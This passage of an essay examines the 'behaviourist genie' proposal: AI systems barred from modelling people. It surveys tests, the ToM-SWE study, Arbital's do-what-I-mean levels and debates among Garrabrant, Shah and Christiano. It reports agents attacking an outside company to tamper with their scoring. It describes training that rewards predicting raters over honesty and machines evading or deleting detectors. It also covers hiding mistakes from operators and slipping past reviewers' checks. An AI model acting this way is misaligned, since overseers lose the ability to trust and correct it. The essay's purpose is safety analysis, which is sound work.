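A machine passes if the gain is zero for every fact about the speaker. The network computes its activations from the input, so they can't contain more information about the speaker than the whole input does. The gain can still be positive, because the network can combine the input with what it learned in training, or draw inferences that a word count misses. Garg applied this kind of comparison to a network trained on the board game Othello, where pieces change colour during play. When the probe had to classify pieces as black or white, activations added nothing to a record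 of who had placed each piece, but they added 18 points when it had to classify pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move.

Garg thinks that a fair test for user attributes would need conversations whose wording doesn't give the attribute away. Some clue has to remain, so the best material would probably contain clues that only a well-read listener would notice, and a name can be one. Given a name and an occupation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific achievements of 61 to 71 per cent of the famous users in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. Those facts were not in the conversation, so at least for famous people, the model has information about the speaker that the wording doesn't supply, though it would have no such information about the woman with the shed.

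A machine can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a household machine infers from the woman's phrasing that she is elderly and lives alone, so it carries the boxes indoors instead of leaving them on the lawn. If her grandson reads out the same words, it makes the same inference and does the same thing. It therefore passes the behavioural test, even though its activations may contain a detailed representation of her. A machine that had such a representation but ignored it when choosing what to do would also pass.

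Suppose another machine responds only to registered voices. It empties the shed for the woman but does nothing for a stranger who uses the same words, so it fails the behavioural test. But it may store nothing about her except a voiceprint and a permission, in which case it passes the representational test if that test counts the voiceprint as part of the input.

The right test depends on the danger. A family that wants an order to have the same result whoever gives it needs the behavioural test. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about what a faulty or badly trained machine might do with information about people. They would need the representational test, because a machine can start using information it has so far ignored. Neither test would detect a generic speaker model, which is the same for everyone.

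### What developers ask their models to do

The companies that make the leading assistants want them to consider the speaker's intentions. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's models should likewise consider the intent behind a request as well as its wording, and act on what the user has reasonably implied without overstepping.

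A model might follow much of this advice by modelling only a generic speaker, but the products also supply information about individuals. Claude Code has memory files that accumulate facts about its user, which could include a note that she says "shed" when she means "garage". These assistants are therefore not behaviourist genies. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid their models to manipulate users, which restricts how a model may use its understanding of a person, but Yudkowsky wanted to restrict the understanding itself.

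## What pushes a system back towards modelling people, and can it be limited?

Anyone who wanted to build a behaviourist genie today would have to strip information about people from a language model, or train a machine that never had it. They would then have to stop the machine from acquiring that information later, even though several ordinary parts of building and using an AI tend to supply it.

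### Why models of people come back

The simplest reason to model people is that it improves results. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent a partner used only to model the user. The partner reads records of earlier sessions, keeps notes on the user's habits and preferences, and advises the coding agent when it asks. The test had 500 programming problems with deliberately vague instructions. A language model played the user, following one of 15 profiles drawn from real developers, and some of these simulated users could refuse to answer if the agent asked too much at once. With Claude Sonnet 4, the coding agent solved 18.1 per cent of the problems alone and 59.7 per cent with its partner. On a similar benchmark with no past sessions to learn from, the partner raised the rate only from 51.9 to 63.4 per cent.

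The benchmark's design made past sessions matter, so the gain might be smaller in ordinary work. Still, when 17 professional developers tried the system on their own projects for three weeks, they accepted 74 per cent of the partner's suggestions unchanged and another 12 per cent with changes. Using a very small model as the partner added only two cents to a session that cost about $1.08, and the pair still solved 38 per cent of a sample of the problems. A company that left out the user model would therefore save very little money and give up a lot of the benefit. The block-game builder similarly lost out by ignoring who was speaking, earning 120 points instead of 180.

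Training can have the same effect even if nobody gives the machine any records. Many AI systems learn from people's ratings of their answers. Suppose the raters are wrong about one question in ten. A machine that always gives the true answer gets approval 90 per cent of the time, while one that predicts what the rater believes and gives that answer gets it every time, so training favours the predictor. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* considers giving the machine so little information about people that it can't predict them and answers honestly instead. This depends on the information staying hidden, but every rating reveals a little more about the rater.

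The ratings in Zhou and colleagues' experiment support the same conclusion. The simulated user gave high marks to work that had failed at a rate of 21.5 per cent with the partner and 8.8 per cent without it. The researchers read 44 of these cases and concluded that the user was rewarding careful investigation and clear communication, and that the agent had not misled anyone. Even so, training a system on such ratings would reward it for modelling the user on jobs it had failed to do.

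In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported on a cybersecurity evaluation during which AI agents had attacked an outside company. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. A program did the scoring, but if people had done it, the same motive would have given the agents a reason to study people.

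Developers add to the pressure when they discard versions that disappoint them. The effect of this selection compounds over rounds of testing, although Kumar and Garrabrant thought it was weak because it acts only once per round. Suppose five of 100 versions happen to fit their output to the developers' tastes. Those five each have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a round, and the others have a 60 per cent chance. In expected numbers, the five make up about 7 per cent of the survivors after one round, 29 per cent after five rounds and 75 per cent after ten. Testers of a behaviourist genie would presumably reject versions that misread their orders, and a version that had somehow picked up facts about the testers would misread fewer.

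Lastly, an instruction is evidence about its author. "Empty the shed by Friday" shows that the woman has a shed and a deadline, and would rather not do the job herself. A hundred such orders would show when she goes out, what she is willing to throw away and how she reacts to mistakes. Designers could limit how much the machine learns about her by erasing its memory after each job, but then it would have to ask again about anything it had learned.

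### Levels of doing what I mean

How much a machine needs to model people depends on how much it has to work out for itself. Arbital's do-what-I-mean hierarchy has six levels, and each needs more information about people than the one below. Arbital illustrates levels 1, 2 and 4 with an instruction to cure a cancer, and the other rows of the table extend the same example.

| Level | What the machine does | What it has to represent about people |
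|---|---|---|
| 1. No understanding of intentions | Might propose a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient, which the user has to veto | Nothing |
| 2. Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | Plans to seal the blood vessels it cuts, without anyone asking | That people value health, and which other things matter to them |
| 3. Do What You Know I Understood | Reports that the treatment will leave the patient infertile, because the doctor doesn't seem to expect this | What its users believe will happen |
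| 4. Do What I Know I Mean | Guesses that the user wants this person to be healthier, for unselfish reasons | A psychological model that predicts how users behave and what this shows about their preferences |
| 5. Do What I Don't Know I Mean | Warns the user that the patient has refused surgery, since knowing this might change the user's mind | How a user's wishes would change with more knowledge |
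| 6. Extrapolated volition | Does what the user, or everyone, would have asked for if they were as clever as the machine, which may not be a cure | How people would decide if they knew more and reasoned better |

A machine at level 2 has information about what people generally care about, so it would pause before destroying the photographs in the blue box. A machine at level 3 could also detect that the woman expects the box to hold magazines. This makes it safer, because it can tell her about the photographs before it acts. But to do so it has to keep a list of its users' mistaken expectations, and a machine with bad aims could use the same list to choose what to hide.

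Arbital links the danger of deception mainly to accurate psychological models, which appear at level 4. It also names several other risks of going to higher levels, including mindcrime and users who stop checking. Doing what people mean is also a very complicated goal, so it is harder to train and more likely to break, though less so if the machine uses it only to flag problems in plans that a simpler process produced.

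A machine at level 5 or 6 might produce questions that are harmful to consider, such as whether the user would like to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes because a cleverer version of them would want to. Even if the machine were safe, getting every wish without effort might be bad for the people giving the orders.

A behaviourist genie could probably go no higher than about Level 2 with the public, and even at that level somebody has to tell it what people care about.

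### An approved class of models

Yudkowsky's definition allows the genie some models of minds, so the designers need a list of permitted models and a way to catch all the others. According to Arbital, this might take:

- a class of human models simple enough that none of them could be a conscious being;
- a detector that notices every time the machine tries to model a human, including when it is modelling something that humans have partly shaped;
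- a way to notice and stop attempts to model distant civilisations;
- a way to make these restrictions last if the machine modifies itself.

Limiting the modelling of people might also take a "nonperson predicate", a test that passes a computation only if it definitely isn't a person. The test would have to cover every hypothesis the machine might consider and every program it might run, leave no loopholes, and still pass enough harmless computations for the machine to work.

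Distant civilisations may be the easiest minds to stop a machine from modelling. Nobody has seen any, so the machine can leave them out without making its other predictions worse. It can't leave out humans so easily, because they have shaped nearly everything in a town. To plan a trip to the tip, for example, it has to predict traffic, which consists of people driving. A detector that blocked every model of traffic would stop the machine planning the trip. One that allowed such models would have to distinguish a count of cars from a theory of why a particular neighbour leaves home at eight.

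Learning makes detection harder still. Suppose the machine tries a million hypotheses a day, 1,000 of them contain a forbidden model, and the detector catches 99.9 per cent of those. On average, it misses one a day. If models of people improve predictions, the machine will tend to keep the ones the detector misses, so the models that remain will be those it is worst at recognising. A machine that can rewrite itself may also remove the detector, since its predictions would improve without it.

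Designers might instead be able to remove the ability to model people from an existing language model. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) did something like this to several open models in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, though they wanted to learn how the ability works rather than make the models safer.

1. They estimated how much each of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, affected its answers to questions about false beliefs.
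2. They set aside the parameters that also mattered for predicting ordinary text.
3. They replaced the rest, in some cases only 0.001 per cent of the parameters, with an average value.

The models did much worse on the false-belief questions, and their predictions of ordinary text hardly changed. But most of the models also did worse on a broad exam of knowledge and understanding, and they had trouble copying text they had just received, especially long passages. The removed parameters affect how a model keeps track of where words are, so the models may have failed the false-belief questions because they lost track of where words were in the story, not because they lost the concept of a belief. In models that handle word positions differently, Wu and colleagues found no set of parameters whose removal had a large effect.

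Other methods might separate the two abilities better. But designers who tested a model this way and saw its theory-of-mind scores drop sharply could easily conclude that it no longer had any information about minds, when it had only become worse at reading.

### A better model of the operators only

Arbital's possible exception for the programmers would let the machine model some of their intentions in more detail while knowing little about anyone else. In the woman's case, this model might be a form with fixed entries, such as her private names for things, her current tasks and how often the machine's guesses about her have been right. Designers could read the form and confirm that it contained nothing about what flatters or frightens her. They would have to keep everything else she said or did from the machine, including how she responded to its reports.

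Operators also check the machine's work and can switch it off, so the exception for operators gives the machine its best model of the people it would be most dangerous for it to predict. Arbital's condition is that the model must not be good enough for psychological manipulation, but there is no obvious threshold. The amount of detail is a poor guide, because the machine could hide a mistake from an operator if its model recorded only that she never reads past the first paragraph of a report.

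### Known algorithms

Arbital also describes known-algorithm AIs, which modify themselves very little or not at all, so their designers mostly know what they compute and how they represent things. The designers of a behaviourist genie of this sort would give it a limited set of abilities, none of them much use for modelling people, so it would need no general detector for minds. Their main task would be to stop it from building a model of people somewhere else, so they would have to prevent it from rewriting itself or creating other programs to work for it.

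Human monitors could also approve each new subject before the machine started to model it, and never approve subjects such as "how to manipulate a programmer". Arbital warns that this takes constant vigilance, particularly if the machine tries to open a new area of human modelling once per second. That would be 86,400 requests a day, and spending a minute on each would take 180 people working eight-hour days. Tired reviewers would start to approve subjects by their labels, and could let the machine model people under a harmless-sounding label such as "foot traffic near the shed".

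The larger problem is that training produces the algorithms of today's most capable systems, and designers don't know what those algorithms are. The designers of CLIPS know more about how their system works, since they chose its goals and its planning method, but it relies on a language model to connect those goals to words. If they replaced the language model with something they understood completely, CLIPS would probably be unable to handle most of ordinary English.

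### Training without human text

Another approach is to keep people out of the training data. In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal he called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use tools for inspecting its internal workings to make sure that it wasn't modelling anything else. Kumar and Garrabrant had earlier suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video.

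The data to withhold would include more than novels and chat logs, because a physics textbook shows what its readers find confusing and a set of engineering problems shows what people want to build. Inspection would have to catch anything the system inferred from such material. Hubinger also pointed out that a system that considers only its own subject could still create another system without that limit, and the guarantee wouldn't automatically apply to the new system.

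Garrabrant came to favour this approach for a reason that isn't in his article with Kumar. In 2021 he told Rohin Shah, who had led the work on inferring Alice's preferences from the state of her room, that he was pessimistic about distinguishing a machine that models humans honestly from one that models them to manipulate them. It seemed more feasible to him, perhaps after 20 years of work, to distinguish a machine that thinks about physics from one that thinks about humans at all. If he is right, allowing an approved class of human models would give up much of the benefit of the restriction, because the designers would again have to separate good models of people from bad ones.

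Shah agreed that such a system might be safer at first, because it can't easily trick people it knows nothing about. He was much more worried about a far more intelligent system, which might seek more resources, learn about the outside world to get them, and find out about humans very quickly. Garrabrant replied that he wouldn't want to rely on the approach for ever. Someone in the audience asked about a machine that reasons about agents in general and attacks whoever is running it, without learning that they are human. Garrabrant thought reasoning about agents in general was already worrying, though less so than reasoning about humans. He wasn't sure a very powerful system could do without reasoning about agents.

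STEM AI can't carry out household orders on its own, because a system with no human text in its training can't read "Empty the shed by Friday". Somebody would have to translate the order into a formal language first.

### An interpreter and an executor

Designers could divide the work between two systems. An interpreter models people, talks to the person giving the instructions and writes a description of the task. An executor carries out the task using only that description and its observations of the physical world. If the person says "the shed" but means her garage, the interpreter writes down the garage's position, and the executor receives no information about her odd use of the word.

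ToM-SWE divides its work in a similar way for other reasons, such as sparing the coding agent from reading long histories. The division doesn't seem to have hurt performance, since a single agent doing both jobs solved only 27 per cent of the problems in a preliminary test of 100. But the coding agent also talks to the user and receives its partner's account of her preferences, so it learns more about her than an ordinary coding agent does. A designer who wanted to keep the coding agent ignorant of the user would have to remove both sources of information.

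They would also have to limit what the description can contain. A form with 12 questions and eight possible answers to each can be completed in 8¹² ways, so it can convey at most 36 bits of information about its author. At 20 orders a day, that comes to about 33 kilobytes a year, enough for several pages of notes. Erasing the executor's memory after each job would stop it from building up a picture of her. A free-text description would be more flexible, but it could contain anything, including advice on how to get past her checks.

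The form is also likely to leave things out. If the executor opens a box and finds photographs that nobody mentioned, it has to stop and send a question back. It learns a little more about what somebody values from each answer. If it can't ask, it has to follow a fixed rule, such as keeping anything the form doesn't cover.

Training could also undo the separation. If developers reward both systems whenever the woman is pleased, the executor is again learning from her approval with each job. To prevent this, they would need to reward the executor for matching the description, measured with instruments where possible. The executor would then get a perfect score for matching even a bad description, and the interpreter would be held responsible for the error.

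The interpreter remains the weak point, since it has all the information about people that the executor lacks. It can't carry boxes or light fires, which removes some dangers, but it can manipulate people with words alone, and it has to talk to them. An interpreter that could only read orders and fill in forms would be safer, but it couldn't ask the woman what she meant or read her order back to her. Somebody would still have to check the forms, and people aren't very good at finding what a specification leaves out.

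### Is the restriction worth it?

Christiano doubted that people would accept the loss of usefulness or that the restriction would help much. He thought the idea might matter one day, but only if every other reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and the world, or a group in control of it, was very well coordinated. Until then, he thought there were more urgent things to work on.

Arbital claims less for the behaviourist genie than Christiano's objection might suggest. It presents the design as one of the few known restrictions that might make an AI safer without making it too weak to change the course of events, and accepts that most of the other problems of building a safe genie would remain. A ban on modelling people could also limit the damage from undiscovered bugs. Christiano's doubt seems strongest against a ban that developers add late. If a machine behaves well only until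 it starts modelling people, a filter that prevents the modelling hides the fault without fixing it.

Shah's main objection was that developers would have to give up much of their oversight of a machine's reasoning if the machine must not learn about people. People can judge a machine by its results alone, or they can also look at how it reached them and correct its reasoning. Looking at the reasoning is one of the main ways to catch a machine that gets good results for bad reasons. But a machine that learns from these corrections also learns what its overseers notice, what they approve of and how they think.

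At first, Shah thought that how much a system models humans depends mainly on its task rather than the source of its feedback. By the end of the conversation, he accepted that feedback on reasoning can add a lot of information about humans when the task is something like physics. His made-up figures were ten times as much information for physics and about 1 per cent more for sales or marketing, where the task itself is about people. An order to empty a shed is presumably somewhere in between. The machine learns little about the woman who gave the order if she only looks into the empty shed on Friday. But if she reviews its plan beforehand and crosses out "take photographs to the tip", she saves the photographs and also teaches it something about what she cares about.

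Garrabrant saw this as a choice between two risks. A system that learns to reason without human guidance may reason in an alien way that nobody can follow, and one that learns from human guidance may become too good at predicting its guides. He wasn't sure which was worse, but wanted more research on the first because so few people were working on it. Shah thought the plan with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work and would have put the resources into that. Regardless of who was right, he thought it was worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.
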